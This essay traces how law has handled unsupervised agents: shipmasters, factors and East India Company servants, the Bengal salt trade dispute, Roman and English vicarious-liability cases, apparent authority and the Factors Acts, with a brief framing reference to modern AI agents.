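# Liability for Agents Beyond Supervision: Shipmasters, Factors, Chartered Companies and AI Agents

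## What could a distant owner not see or control?

Before the telegraph, anyone who traded overseas had to do it through other people. The person who acts is the *agent*, and the person or firm he acts for is the *principal*. Anyone else who deals with the agent or is harmed by what he does is a *third party*. Unlike a messenger, an agent can change his principal's legal position. He can sign a contract that the principal must honor, or sink someone's boat and expose the principal to a claim. Over centuries, merchants, shipowners and courts worked out rules for agents whom nobody could watch or reach for months at a time. Those rules are interesting again now that firms use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as making purchases or changing software, with little step-by-step supervision.

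The roles in older seaborne trade were fairly stable. A *shipowner* often stayed ashore. The owner, or whoever operated the ship, appointed a *master*, or captain, who ran the vessel and bought supplies in ports the owner might never visit. The cargo could belong to someone else, who might send a *supercargo*, an agent who travelled with the goods and sold them at the destination, or rely on a *factor*, who often lived in the foreign port and traded there on the merchant's behalf. From about 1600, *chartered companies*, trading corporations with privileges from a state, used people in most of these roles at once. The English East India Company held a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, and its employees, or *company servants*, ranged from young clerks to governors.

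East India Company agents were usually six to eight months from London, according to Erikson and Bearman's *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), which draws on the records of 4,572 Company voyages. One ship, the *Prince Augustus*, left England on 25 November 1722 and reached Mokha, on the Red Sea, 190 days later, on 3 June 1723. An owner who sent a question therefore waited a year or more for the answer.

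### The salt letters, 1764–1768

A dispute over the salt trade shows how that delay limited an owner's control. By the early 1760s the Company's servants in Bengal had pushed into the province's internal trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco, and claimed for their own goods a duty exemption that the Company held only for its imports and exports. On 8 February 1764 the Directors, the Company's board in London, ordered them to stop. The shareholders, some of them friendly to the servants, then asked the board to reconsider, and the Directors sent a second letter on 1 June.

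Robert Clive, the soldier whose victories had made the Company dominant in Bengal, was about to go out as governor. He quoted that second letter at length in *Lord Clive's Speech*, when he defended his conduct to the House of Commons in 1772. The Directors kept the ban in force until a fairer plan could be "formed and adopted". They could not frame one themselves, "destitute as we are of the information and lights necessary to guide us". So they told the council in Calcutta to consult the nawab, the ruler of Bengal, draft a plan that served him, the Company and its servants, and send it home for directions.

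Clive sailed with the letter and landed in May 1765, some time after a copy had arrived on another ship. In September his committee adopted a plan and put it into effect immediately. A Society of Trade took over the salt business and paid the Company a duty. Senior officials and army officers held shares in the Society according to rank.

The Directors in London refused in a letter of 17 May 1766, which arrived in December, fifteen months after the Society had started. Malcolm, in *The Life of Robert, Lord Clive*, a friendly biography based on the family's papers, explains that Clive thought the Society's affairs too far advanced to stop at once and let it run until September 1767. Clive's successor gave it another year to collect its debts. It closed in September 1768, more than four and a half years after the first order to stop.

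The Directors in London and Clive in India each lacked information about the other. On 17 May 1766, the Directors signed the letter that took away the senior officers' salt income. They did not know that junior officers were resigning en masse over a cut in their allowances, or that Clive had reached the garrison at Monghyr two days earlier to put down the protest. Clive, in turn, could not see why the Directors had taken the salt money away without replacing it. According to a private letter that Malcolm prints, they feared that shareholders would demand a bigger dividend if news of a generous settlement got out.

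Delay does not excuse everything here, though. In February 1765 the Directors had written a third time, forbidding any step towards renewing the trade without their express leave. By September 1766, when the committee set up the Society's second year, it had another letter condemning the trade as a violation of orders. Clive replied that the Directors could not have known, when they wrote, how much had changed in Bengal. His argument had some merit, but he also had a share in the profits. From London, it was hard to tell whether an agent was using good judgment based on more recent information or enriching himself.

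### Three ways to be in the dark

The first difficulty was that an agent could do things the principal could not observe, which economists call *hidden action*. London could see that a ship had missed the season for rounding the Cape, but had much more difficulty telling whether the master had met bad weather or had stayed in Asia to trade for himself. Clive had the same problem one level down, with the agents the Society sent up-country to sell its salt. They had agreed, under a severe penalty, to take a five per cent commission and not to trade on their own account. Clive told the Commons that they had misused their power and had not kept strictly to the contract.

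*Hidden information* is what the principal doesn't know about the world, and it is a problem even if the agent behaves perfectly. The Directors, for example, admitted that they lacked the "lights" to write a salt policy. They could ask the people on the spot, but those people's own conduct was in question. Erikson and Bearman note that employees were the Company's main source of market news, and that ships' officers carried home the reports the factors had written. The officers and factors spent months together at sea or in port, so they had plenty of time to agree on a story.

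A distant owner's instructions were also *incomplete*, because nobody can write an order for every case and circumstances change while the letter is at sea. The Directors had told Calcutta to protect the nawab's revenues. Before the committee's plan took effect, the nawab had handed those revenues to the Company in return for a fixed annual payment. Clive decided that the Company now "stood in his shoes" and that the nawab's interest no longer had to be considered. The letter also spoke of a plan being "formed and adopted" without saying who was to adopt it. London had asked for the plan to be sent home for directions, so its reading was the better one, but the wording left just enough room for another.

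Longer instructions help up to a point. The Royal African Company, which traded in enslaved people from West Africa, kept adding clauses to the letters it gave its captains, often after something had gone wrong.

### Control, compensation and exposure

Distance makes it harder to get an agent to serve his principal, and it also raises the question of who bears the loss when the agent harms someone else. Suppose a master carelessly sinks a fishing boat off a foreign coast. Working out what pay, threat or instruction would have made him keep a better lookout is a problem of control. Someone must still bear the loss, whether the fisherman, the master or the shipowner. If it is the shipowner, his liability could be limited to the value of the ship or extend to everything he owns.

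These problems need separate answers. Even perfect audits don't compensate a fisherman whose boat has sunk. Making the shipowner pay in full compensates him, but it may discourage people from owning ships. Capping the owner's loss keeps people investing in ships but leaves the victim to bear part of the damage.

*The Making of British India*, a collection of documents, prints a letter of 25 April 1762 in which Warren Hastings, then a Company servant in Bengal, described a journey inland. Most of the small towns emptied and the shopkeepers shut their shops as his party approached, because soldiers marching ahead had behaved so badly. Hastings wrote that some of the worst offenders elsewhere were impostors who dressed as the Company's Indian troops or falsely called themselves agents of the English. Orders from London could not stop such men from taking a shopkeeper's stock, and he could hardly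 check their papers.

What such a person could claim from an absent principal depends on two distinctions.

*Liability in contract* comes from a bargain. If a factor buys cotton on credit for his merchant and the merchant refuses to pay, the seller sues for the price, and the main dispute is likely to be whether the factor had authority to buy. *Liability for wrongs*, which English lawyers call tort, needs no bargain. The fisherman, who never agreed to anything with the shipowner, claims that the people sailing the ship had a duty to avoid the harm it did him.

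The other distinction is between personal fault and vicarious liability. An owner is *personally at fault* if he sends out a ship he knows to be rotten, or gives it to a man he knows to be a drunkard. *Vicarious liability* is liability for another person's wrong without any fault of one's own. An owner who chose a good master and gave him sensible orders still pays for the master's wrong. The distinction matters more at a distance, because an owner six months away can seldom be careless about the handling of a ship he cannot see. If courts held principals liable only for personal fault, a principal would often be safer from liability when his agent was harder to supervise.

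### When does cheating pay?

A small piece of arithmetic helps with the control problem. Take an agent who is *risk-neutral*, meaning that he cares only about what he gains or loses on average. He has a chance to cheat his principal and gain G. With probability p the principal catches and punishes him. He then forfeits a *bond*, a sum promised in advance if he breaks stated duties, of which the principal can actually collect B. He also loses his post, which is worth V to him: everything he expected to earn by keeping it, over and above what he could earn elsewhere. Cheating costs him p × (B + V) on average, so he stays honest if

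p × (B + V) ≥ G.

Suppose an agent can gain £1,000 by cheating but, if caught, would lose a £500 bond and a post worth £1,500. He has £2,000 to lose, so the condition holds if p, the probability that the principal catches him, is at least 0.5. Small changes in these amounts change that threshold considerably.

| Situation | G | B | V | Lowest p that keeps him honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | £1,000 | £500 | £1,500 | 0.5 |
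| The principal cannot collect the bond | £1,000 | £0 | £1,500 | 0.67 |
| The gain doubles | £2,000 | £500 | £1,500 | 1.0 |
| The agent is about to retire | £1,000 | £500 | £0 | None: even certain punishment is too weak |

Late punishment also weakens the threat. The National Archives list a volume containing the Company's legal case against the Society of Trade. The lawyers' opinions in it run from June 1772, nearly seven years after the Society began, to February 1773. If an agent discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a £2,000 penalty seven years away deters him only as much as a £1,026 penalty today, and the necessary p rises from 0.5 to about 0.97.

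Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concluded that the Company enforced its contracts through private trade and the threat of dismissal, and that salaries and bonds served little purpose. In the terms used here, V mattered far more than B.

The salt figures suggest why salary mattered so little. A member of the Calcutta council earned £350 a year, according to Malcolm, and Clive's lowest estimate of a councillor's annual profit from the Society was £7,000, twice what he would earn in salary over ten years. If his salary had been all he could lose, even certain detection would not have kept him out of the salt trade. The Directors saw the £7,000 as G, the reward for disobeying them, but Clive meant it as V, a lawful income so large that nobody would risk it for a bribe.

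The condition leaves out a good deal, including honest error. A master who loses a cargo to a storm may look just like one who sold it, and if the principal sometimes punishes the innocent, an agent has less to gain from honesty. If an honest agent runs a 10 per cent risk of the same punishment, the principal in the starting case must catch real cheats 60 per cent of the time rather than 50.

It also leaves out loyalty and conscience. In 1763 the nawab abolished internal duties for everyone, which put Indian merchants on equal terms with the Company's servants. The Calcutta council resolved to make him restore the duties on Indian merchants. Only Hastings and the governor, Henry Vansittart, dissented, and money does not obviously explain why they did.

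The most serious gap is harm to outsiders that profits the principal. The condition covers an agent who cheats his principal. An agent who exploits outsiders and shares the proceeds with his principal falls outside it, and the principal has no financial reason to catch him. The Directors felt the temptation to share in such profits. In the letter of June 1764 they objected that the servants' terms of trade injured the nawab and the people of Bengal, but they also complained that nobody had looked after the Company's interest in so lucrative a trade. The Society's second-year plan would have brought the Company about £160,000 a year in duty. The Directors rejected it, though the financial calculation gave them no reason to, and blamed the inland trade for years of bloodshed.

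## Why did an absent owner have to answer for a shipmaster or factor?

An owner who profits when his agent exploits outsiders has little reason to stop him, unless the outsiders can make the owner pay. More than two thousand years ago, Roman magistrates gave that power to people who did business with a shipmaster.

Under older Roman law, a contract bound only the people who made it. A master's agreements could not bind the person he sailed for, as Stanojlović (2025) explains in *Navigating the Legal Waters*. If the master was a slave, no court would enforce the agreement against him either, so a merchant who sold him a sail on credit might have nobody to sue. The praetor, the magistrate who decided which claims the courts would hear, responded with an edict, probably in the years after 218 BC, that allowed a new claim against the ship's operator, the *actio exercitoria*.

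### The action against the operator

The main texts survive in *Justinian's Digest*, a sixth-century collection of extracts from Roman jurists, available in English from the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide. Most of the extracts on this action come from Ulpian, who wrote in the early third century.

The person to sue was the *exercitor*, whom the translation calls the owner. "Operator" is closer, because Ulpian defines him as whoever receives all the ship's earnings, whether he owns the ship or leases it. He was liable for the whole debt, even if the voyage had earned nothing. If a master ordered repairs for 10,000 sesterces, the shipwright could claim the full amount from the operator. The master had to be acting in the business for which the operator had appointed him, but the master's age and status made no difference.

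The creditor could still sue the master. Paul, another jurist, wrote that "no action is transferred by this edict, but one is added". But once the creditor had sued either the master or the operator, he could not sue the other. The operator was usually the better target if he was rich and within reach, and the master if he was a free man, solvent and at the port. The operator got no matching action against people who had dealt with his master. Ulpian thought the operator didn't need one, since he could sue the master on the contract between them.

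Several people often operated a ship together. If four partners with equal shares appointed a master and he left a bill of 8,000, the creditor could collect all of it from any one of them. That partner then had to recover 2,000 from each of the others. Gaius explained that someone who has contracted with one person should not have to split his claim among several opponents. Partners who ran the ship themselves instead of appointing a master each owed only a share.

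Ulpian begins his defense of the edict by noting that voyages require people to deal with shipmasters whose status or character they often don't know. They can ask about a shop's manager before doing business with him, but with a shipmaster, "frequently neither the place nor the time permits a satisfactory decision".

A parallel action, the *actio institoria*, covered shop managers and reached well beyond shops. One jurist applied it to a baker who regularly sent his slave out to sell bread. If the slave took money in advance for daily deliveries and then failed to make them, the baker was liable, provided he had allowed customers to pay that way. A shopkeeper who sent a slave to a distant place to buy goods and ship them home was also liable for the slave's purchases, and that slave's role was close to the later factor's.

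Ulpian gave a different reason for this second action, which was that since we gain from what our managers do, it is fair that their contracts should bind us. Lazo (2015), in *Acciones adyecticias y limitación de responsabilidad*, finds several ideas in the two passages: correcting unequal information, giving the outsider someone worth suing, and matching gains with burdens. Lazo also reports the historian David Johnston's view that Roman jurists were uneasy about unlimited liability and gradually narrowed the cases in which it applied.

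Ulpian's point about information doesn't fully explain why the operator was liable, because a supplier who knows nothing about a master can avoid the risk by refusing him credit. But a master who cannot buy rope on credit may lose the ship, so the refusal would hurt the operator too. An operator who is liable for his master's contracts gives suppliers a reason to extend credit in a port where nobody knows either man, and he might well have agreed to that liability in advance.

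### Bargains with the master, wrongs by the crew

That argument explains liability for contracts but not for theft, since a passenger whose baggage a deckhand steals has not given the deckhand credit. Ulpian therefore treated wrongs separately. If someone lent money to an ordinary sailor, the operator owed nothing, because appointing a master invites people to contract only with the master. But the operator was liable for wrongs committed by a sailor or anyone else on board to work the ship. Ulpian wrote that an operator who takes on sailors should see that they are free of negligence and fraud.

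The claim covered any offence by the crew, and the victim did not have to show that the operator had hired badly, even though the claim sounds like an accusation of careless hiring.

Stanojlović lists separate praetorian actions for theft and for damage by those on a ship, along with a stricter liability for goods taken on board for safekeeping. The stricter rule also applied to innkeepers and stablekeepers. Ulpian argued that without it, those it covered could conspire with thieves against their own customers. This is a problem of hidden action, because a merchant whose bales vanish at sea cannot know whether pirates took them or the crew sold them. If he had to prove the crew's guilt, he would often recover nothing.

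These remedies covered only harm on board, so they were of little use to bystanders, such as a fisherman whose boat the ship had run down.

### English judges and the absent merchant

Scottish judges applied the Roman action almost unchanged. In the Court of Session's *Carnegie v Napier* (1672), a skipper had stowed a pack of flax under a cargo of coal. The ship leaked, and seawater mixed with coal dust ruined the flax. The owners argued that they had made no contract with the merchant and that each should pay at most in proportion to his share in the ship. The merchant gave the Roman reply that a claimant should not have to divide his claim among several opponents, and the judges held every owner liable for the full damage.

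English judges reached a similar position less directly. In *Morse v Slue*, decided the same year, the defendant was the master of a ship lying in the Thames. Robbers had boarded at night, pretending to be press masters, the officers who took men for the navy, and had carried off a merchant's goods. Molloy's English treatise on maritime law, *De jure maritimo et navali* (1676), describes what is evidently this case without naming it. The master pleaded that he had posted a sufficient guard and locked the goods under the hatches, and that he had no share in the ship and was only a servant on a salary. His lawyers added that if anyone had to pay, it was the owners.

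The court made him pay because he took a reward for carrying the goods and could have bargained for an exception when he accepted them. Having the usual number of men aboard was no defence, because the ship needed enough to protect the cargo. According to Molloy, only an act of God or an enemy would have excused him.

*Morse v Slue* concerned the master's liability, though writers often cite it for the owner's. Molloy treated the owner's liability as settled. The merchant could hold the master, the owners or both liable, but could recover his loss only once.

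In *Boson v Sandford and Others* (1691), a merchant sued the owners of a ship that regularly carried cargo between Topsham, in Devon, and London. He had loaded goods on the ship, and something other than the sea had damaged them. He had delivered the goods to the master and did not know who the part-owners were, but the owners had received the freight money. The court held both the master and the owners liable.

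The judges disagreed about why the owners were liable. Sir Giles Eyre saw no difference between carrying goods by water and by land, so the owners answered for their servants as any carrier did. The Chief Justice, Sir John Holt, who had argued the merchant's side in *Morse v Slue* as a young barrister, gave a reason that applied to all employers, not just carriers: "whoever employs another is answerable for him".

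But the merchant had sued only some of the part-owners, and the court held that he should have joined them all. A Roman or Scottish merchant could sue one owner and leave him to seek contributions from his partners, but an English merchant first had to find out who the partners were, and this one had never heard of them.

Holt soon applied his broad principle to a factor. In *Hern v Nichols*, a buyer complained that he had paid for one kind of silk and received another. The merchant's factor, who was overseas, had made the misrepresentation, and nobody showed that the merchant himself had deceived anyone. Holt held the merchant civilly but not criminally liable. He reasoned that somebody had to bear the loss from the deceit, and that it was more reasonable for this to be "he that employs and puts a trust and confidence in the deceiver" than a stranger.

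The date of the case is uncertain, but it must fall between 1689 and 1710, when Holt was Chief Justice. A modern summary gives 1700, while Swain's *A Historical Examination of Vicarious Liability* (2019) lists it as undated.

In *Hern*, the silk merchant paid because he had put the factor in a position to cheat people. His liability did not depend on the carrier's strict liability for lost goods, which Holt said in *Coggs v Bernard* (1703) did not extend to factors. Ulpian had said much the same about a shipmaster who was dishonest over the price of supplies, holding that the ship's operator should bear the loss rather than the creditor.

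### What is left when nobody can supervise?

People who defend vicarious liability usually say that the owner chose the agent, that he takes the profit, that he can best prevent the loss, or that he can best spread it. If the owner cannot supervise the agent, having chosen him does not put the owner at fault, but it is still a reason for the loss to fall on the owner rather than on the victim, who had no part in the choice. The argument from prevention then covers only what the owner can do before the ship sails. The arguments from profit and from loss-spreading do not depend on supervision, but they face other objections.

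An owner's bad choice of master only partly explains why he was liable. Ulpian said that an operator who appointed a boy as master had only himself to blame, and Molloy advised owners to take care whom they put in command, since the master's acts could cost them money. But an owner who appoints a boy or a drunkard is personally at fault, so a victim can hold him liable without vicarious liability. The harder question is why an owner who chose well should answer for the master. Ulpian didn't limit liability to owners who were to blame, since he also held the operator to contracts made by a substitute whom the master had put in charge, even if the operator had expressly forbidden the master to appoint that man.

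A Massachusetts court gave a better version of the argument in *Yates v. Brown* (1829), a collision case. The ship was under the entire control of a state-commissioned pilot, yet the owners still had to pay. Chief Justice Parker thought it more convenient for the owner to pursue the pilot, whom he had selected, than for the injured party to do so. The owner and the victim may both be innocent, but the owner knows the agent's name and history and may owe him wages, while the victim may have seen him only once.

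Holt's reason in *Hern* is also a comparison, and the obvious objection is that the buyer had trusted the factor too and perhaps could have opened a bale before paying. His reason fits the fisherman better than the customer he was talking about, because a bystander has neither trusted the agent nor had any goods to inspect.

The argument from profit seems to hold at any distance, since an owner collects his freight whether or not he can see the ship. It is harder to apply when the agent keeps the proceeds, as happened in the House of Lords case *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith, & Co* (1912). Emily Lloyd, a widow, took the deeds of two cottages and papers for a £450 mortgage to a Liverpool solicitor's office. The managing clerk, Sandles, got her to sign documents that transferred everything to himself. Frederick Smith, the only partner, gained nothing from the fraud. He was busy with public work and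 let Sandles run that side of the practice unsupervised.

The Court of Appeal had found Smith not liable for that reason, relying on an 1867 judgment that spoke of wrongs committed "for the master's benefit". The House of Lords held that the Court of Appeal had misread that judgment. Sandles had committed the fraud in the kind of business Smith had given him to do, which was enough to make Smith liable. Lord Halsbury quoted *Hern* and said he would be very sorry to see its principle shaken.

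If profit justifies the result, it must be profit from employing agents in general. That seems fair to merchants and solicitors alike, but it doesn't settle how much they should pay. The Scottish owners in 1672 complained that a master's fault could cost far more than the ship could earn. A 1707 argument published on BAILII, the online law library, cites the Dutch jurist Grotius for the view that full liability is contrary to natural equity. The principle that whoever takes the gain should bear the burden could support limited liability as easily as full liability.

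An owner in London cannot tell a master off Sumatra to shorten sail, but liability can still help prevent damage by influencing the decisions the owner makes before the ship leaves. Suppose he can hire an ordinary master for £100, with a 10 per cent chance of doing £1,000 of damage to outsiders, or a better one for £140, with a 4 per cent chance of doing the same damage.

| | Ordinary master | Better master |
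|---|---|---|
| Wage | £100 | £140 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | £100 | £40 |
| Cost to an owner who pays for harm | £200 | £180 |
| Cost to an owner who does not | £100 | £140 |
| Cost to a liable owner who has only £500 | £150 | £160 |

Liability for the harm leads an owner to hire the better master rather than the cheaper one, even if he supervises neither. It also affects whether the ship sails. If the voyage earns £150 before these costs, an owner who is free of liability makes £50 with the ordinary master. A liable owner would lose money with either master, so he keeps the ship in port, which is the right result if the voyage does more harm than good.

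The last row of the table shows a weakness in the argument. A liable owner who has only £500 to lose hires the ordinary master, because he can pay at most half of a £1,000 claim. The argument also assumes that the owner can tell the two masters apart. Molloy mentions one safeguard, which is that few masters in his day sailed without a share in the ship. A master who owns an eighth of the ship has his own reason to keep it off the rocks, but his share does less to protect the people he might cheat ashore.

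On this view, it makes sense to hold both the master and the owner liable, because the master can post another guard immediately and the owner can later refuse to employ him again. A master who cannot pay has less reason to be careful, and one report of *Carnegie* describes skippers as often "of no fortune".

An owner can spread losses without having any control over the agent. If he has a hundred ships, each facing the 10 per cent risk in the table, he can expect about ten claims a year and add roughly £100 to the freight for each voyage. His customers then pay for the harm that shipping does, so no single victim has to bear it. Swain cites a 1961 article by Guido Calabresi as a seminal account of *enterprise liability*, the idea that a business should bear the losses its activity tends to cause.

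The model fits seventeenth-century shipping badly, because someone with one ship cannot spread a large loss over many voyages. Owners reduced the risk by dividing ships into shares, and Molloy writes of eighths and sixteenths. A man with a sixteenth of sixteen ships loses much less when one sinks than a man who owns the whole of it. But under the Roman and Scottish rule a creditor could demand the whole debt from the owner of a sixteenth, so shares protected owners much better against shipwreck than against claims. An owner who paid could recover from his partners only if they were solvent and he could find them.

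### Baty's poison tree

The English lawyer Thomas Baty thought the whole doctrine was a mistake. In *Vicarious Liability* (1916) he called it a "veritable upas tree", after a Javanese tree whose poison was said to kill everything around it. He thought employers were really made to pay because they had deep pockets.

The owner's ability to pay is part of the explanation. The remark about skippers of no fortune shows that lawyers were thinking about who could pay as early as the 1670s, and a right to sue a penniless clerk would not have helped Mrs Lloyd. But wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because the silk merchant answered only for his own factor and not for other merchants' factors, however rich he was. The better explanations for why employing an agent made the owner liable are the owner's profit, his choices before departure, and his advantage over the victim in finding and pursuing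 the agent.

Baty's objection is stronger where those answers are weak. An owner might have a small share in one ship, have agreed to a well-regarded master, and never have received a penny of profit. He could not have prevented the wrong and cannot spread the loss. It is hard to say why he should lose his house, except that the victim did even less to deserve the loss.

Swain, writing a century after Baty, still found vicarious liability "curiously unsatisfactory". In his account, the law was fairly stable from the Middle Ages until challenges began in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. Lawyers rethought it in the mid-nineteenth century, when ideas of fault were becoming more influential, but they never settled whose wrong the employer was paying for. On the *servant's tort* theory, the employee commits the wrong and the employer pays the damages. The *master's tort* theory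 instead treats the employee's act as the employer's own, so the wrong is the employer's. Swain thinks this history helps explain why the modern law is still incoherent.

The two theories usually give the same answer, but they give different answers when the victim cannot sue the agent personally. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953) a wife was injured by the carelessness of her husband, who worked for the same employer. Spouses could not then sue each other for negligence, so the employer argued that there was no liability for him to share. The Court of Appeal held him liable anyway. The praetor had faced a similar difficulty with the slave who bought a sail on credit. Nobody could enforce the bargain against the slave, but the operator owed the full price.

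## How much could a master or factor decide without asking?

A master's contract bound the owner only if it fell within the job the owner had given him, and the other party often couldn't tell what that job covered. Suppose an owner told his master to carry only hemp, and the master signed a contract to carry marble. Either the owner had to honor a contract he had forbidden, or the customer lost a contract that had seemed valid when it was signed.

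### The terms of the appointment

Ulpian sided against the customer in the marble case. He wrote that the appointment "prescribes certain terms to be observed by the contracting parties" (translation from the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide). An owner could appoint a master to collect freight but not to hire out the ship, or to take passengers but not goods. A contract outside those terms did not bind the owner.

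A customer could see some of these limits. Certain ships on the crossing to Brundisium, in southern Italy, were fit only for passengers, and some river boats were unfit for the sea. But he couldn't tell by looking at a ship that its owner had forbidden the master to carry marble. He had to ask and rely on the answer, which is hard to reconcile with Ulpian's own point that people who deal with shipmasters seldom have time for inquiries. Ulpian was just as strict when an owner appointed two masters and required them to act together, saying that anyone who contracted with only one of them had himself to blame.

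Ulpian protected outsiders much more when a master put a substitute in charge. Even if the operator had told the master, "You shall not employ Titius as master", Titius's contracts still bound the operator, because people who used ships needed this protection. Ulpian accepted this more readily for ships than for other businesses.

He did not explain why a ban on marble should bind outsiders when a ban on Titius did not. The most likely reason is that a customer who wants to ship marble can ask whether the ship takes it, but has no reason to ask whether the man giving orders on deck is the one the owner has forbidden. Titius is also unlikely to tell him.

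### The sail that nobody could buy

Loans were harder to judge than cargo, because a master could say that he needed money for the ship and then spend it on himself. The jurist Ofilius divided such cases by the master's intent. If the master borrowed for repairs and later changed his mind, the owner had to repay the loan and had only himself to blame for appointing him. If the master meant to cheat from the start and never said that the money was for the ship, the lender bore the loss.

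Because a lender can't read a master's intentions, Africanus, a second-century jurist, limited what the lender had to prove. In his example, Lucius Titius has appointed Stichus as master of a ship, and Stichus borrows money, saying that it is for repairs. The lender had to know, when he made the loan, that the ship needed repairs, and he could not lend much more than they required and then claim the whole sum from the owner. But he did not have to show that the money had gone into the ship, since that would have forced him to oversee the repairs himself and do the owner's business for him.

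Africanus then imagined someone who lends money for a sail on an island where nobody can get one. Even if the ship has lost her sail and the master asks for a fair amount, the loan does not help the owner, because the master cannot buy a sail there. A lender on the island is better placed to know this than an owner in Rome. Africanus concluded that a creditor must take "some care in the transaction".

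| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The ship needed repairs, and the master later decided to keep the loan | Owner |
| The ship needed no repairs | Lender |
| The ship needed 1,000 of repairs, and the lender advanced 5,000 | Lender, at least for the excess |
| The ship needed a sail, but the island had none | Lender |
| The master meant to steal the money and never mentioned the ship | Lender |

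The lender is responsible for what he could have found out before he lent the money, and the owner for most of what the master does with it afterwards. This division seems sensible because a lender on the spot can easily inspect a damaged ship, but following the master for a month to watch him spend the money would cost more than most loans were worth. The owner can't follow the master either, but he is the one who chose him.

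### Borrowing against the ship, and against other people's goods

A master in a strange port often found that nobody would lend on his owner's name. He could then pledge the ship for a *bottomry* loan, which had to be repaid only if the ship arrived. Lenders charged for this risk. Someone who lends £1,000 on a ship with a one-in-ten chance of sinking needs a promise of about £1,111 to break even, since he will collect it only nine times in ten.

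The debt disappeared only if the ship was completely lost. In *Insurance Co. v. Gossler*, the US Supreme Court considered a bond that would be void if the ship was an "utter loss". According to Justia's summary, a ship that still existed in her owner's hands was not an utter loss, even if repairing her would cost more than she was worth.

Because bottomry was expensive and put the whole ship at risk, the master could use it only in real need. The court in *Gossler* described two necessities. The ship must need repairs or supplies to continue the voyage, and the master must have no other way to raise the money. Africanus had asked only about the first.

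A master who paid the ship's bills himself also took a risk. In *The Castlegate* (1893), the House of Lords held that a master had no claim on the ship for payments he had no authority to charge to the owner, which left him out of pocket. Cremean (2024), in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*, criticizes the broader principle the judges announced but sees little to dispute in the result.

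Sometimes the ship was not worth enough to secure the loan, so the master pledged the cargo as well. This was much harder to justify, because the shipowner had at least appointed him, while the merchants had only hired him to carry their goods.

In *The Gratitudine* (1801), Sir William Scott, the judge of the English High Court of Admiralty, upheld a master's pledge of the cargo. He explained that a master is not normally the cargo owner's agent for selling or pledging goods, and becomes one only when the particular case makes it necessary. Lawyers call such a person an *agent of necessity*. He has authority because something has to be done and nobody present would otherwise have the right to decide what.

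Once he had that authority, judges gave him considerable discretion. Sir Montague Smith gave the usual test in *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872), decided by the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal from Britain's colonies. He said a step was necessary "in a mercantile sense" if, to a wise and prudent man, it was apparently the best for the people the master was acting for. The word "apparently" protected a master whose sensible decision turned out badly.

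But the test also shows that the master was in an awkward position, because he acted for two principals who could want opposite things. A shipowner usually wanted the ship repaired so that she could finish the voyage and earn her freight. The cargo owner might be better off if the master sent the goods on in another ship instead.

### Receipts for goods that were never loaded

A *bill of lading* is the receipt a master signs for cargo. Merchants sold these receipts and borrowed against them while the goods were still at sea, so a lender who had never seen the ship might rely on the master's signature. In *Grant v Norway* (1851), a master had signed a bill for goods that were not on board, and the people who had advanced money on it sued the shipowners.

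The legal historian Michael Lobban reconstructs the argument in a chapter of *Rechtswissenschaft als juristische Doktrin*. Richard Crowder, for the lenders, conceded that the master had no real authority to sign before the goods were aboard. He argued that the master had *apparent authority*, the authority an outsider may reasonably take an agent to have, whatever his private instructions. Crowder reasoned that the owners had appointed the man as master, that masters sign bills of lading, and that the lenders could hardly have known this bill was false. He ended by citing Chief Justice Holt's old remark about the silk merchant's factor, that the loss should fall on whoever trusted the deceiver.

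Butt, for the owners, replied that a master became their agent for this purpose only once the goods were on board. Cresswell, one of the judges, countered that if a partner in a firm fraudulently signs a bill of exchange, a written order to pay money, his partners must still pay an innocent holder. Butt answered that transferring a bill of exchange passed on the contract, while transferring a bill of lading, as the law then stood, passed on only the goods. He also argued that a principal was not liable for an agent's deceit unless the claim was in contract.

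The owners won. Chief Justice Jervis avoided most of this argument and looked at how merchants used the document. A bill of lading begins by describing goods as shipped, so everyone in the trade knew that a master should not sign one for goods that were not on board. He thought this general knowledge gave every holder notice of the limit on the master's authority. An American federal court had started from a similar premise in *Pope v. Nickerson* (1844), where it held that a master's authority came solely from the nature of his employment.

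The weakness in this reasoning is that a lender can know the limit and still be unable to tell whether the master has exceeded it. Africanus made lenders answer for things they could check, such as the state of the ship or the supply of sails. A banker in London holding a bill of lading couldn't inspect a hold in the Indian Ocean, whereas the owners had at least chosen the man who signed the bill.

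In the owners' defense, they never received the goods or earned any freight on them. A dishonest master and shipper could write any value they liked on a false bill, so the ship's capacity did not limit the owners' possible loss. According to WordDisk's *Grant v Norway*, the rule was meant to protect carriers from such collusion, which was not uncommon at the time. It lasted in England until 1992, when Parliament made a bill signed by the master conclusive against the carrier in favor of a lawful holder.

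### Why a factor could sell cotton but not pawn it

Factors raised a similar problem on land. A merchant sent his factor a hundred bales of cotton to sell, and the factor, short of cash, pawned them instead. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court gave the traditional answer in *Kinder v. Shaw* (1807). Chief Justice Parsons said that a factor is only his principal's attorney and must stay within his powers. Authority to sell did not include authority to pawn, so the lender got no right to the goods.

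The distinction between a sale and a pawn makes sense from the merchant's side. He had asked for a sale, which left him with a claim to the price, while a pawn left him with neither the cotton nor the money and paid for something the factor wanted. Under Parsons, the merchant was protected even after some sales. If a factor sold the goods on credit as though they were his own, the merchant could forbid the buyer to pay the factor, and a buyer who did so anyway could have to pay again.

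To an outsider, however, a factor selling cotton looked just like a factor borrowing against it, since both had the cotton in their possession. Suppose the bales were worth £1,000. A buyer who paid the factor £1,000 would keep them, but a lender who just as honestly advanced £700 on them would lose his security to an overseas merchant he had never heard of. The lender would have only a claim against the factor, who was probably bankrupt.

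Lenders complained, and the British Parliament gave way in stages through the Factors Acts. Acts of 1823 and 1825 protected lenders who took a factor for the owner of the goods. This was little help to banks in trading ports, which usually knew when they were dealing with a factor. An Act of 1842 extended the protection to lenders who knew they were dealing with a factor but lent in good faith and without notice that he was exceeding his authority.

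The Factors Act 1889 consolidated the rules. If an owner lets a mercantile agent have goods, or the documents that represent them, the agent's sale or pledge in the ordinary course of business is as valid as if the owner had expressly authorized it, provided the buyer or lender acts in good faith and has no notice that the agent lacks authority. A lender who takes the goods as security for an old debt gets only the rights the agent had against them, because the lender has advanced no new money in reliance on the agent's possession of the goods or documents.

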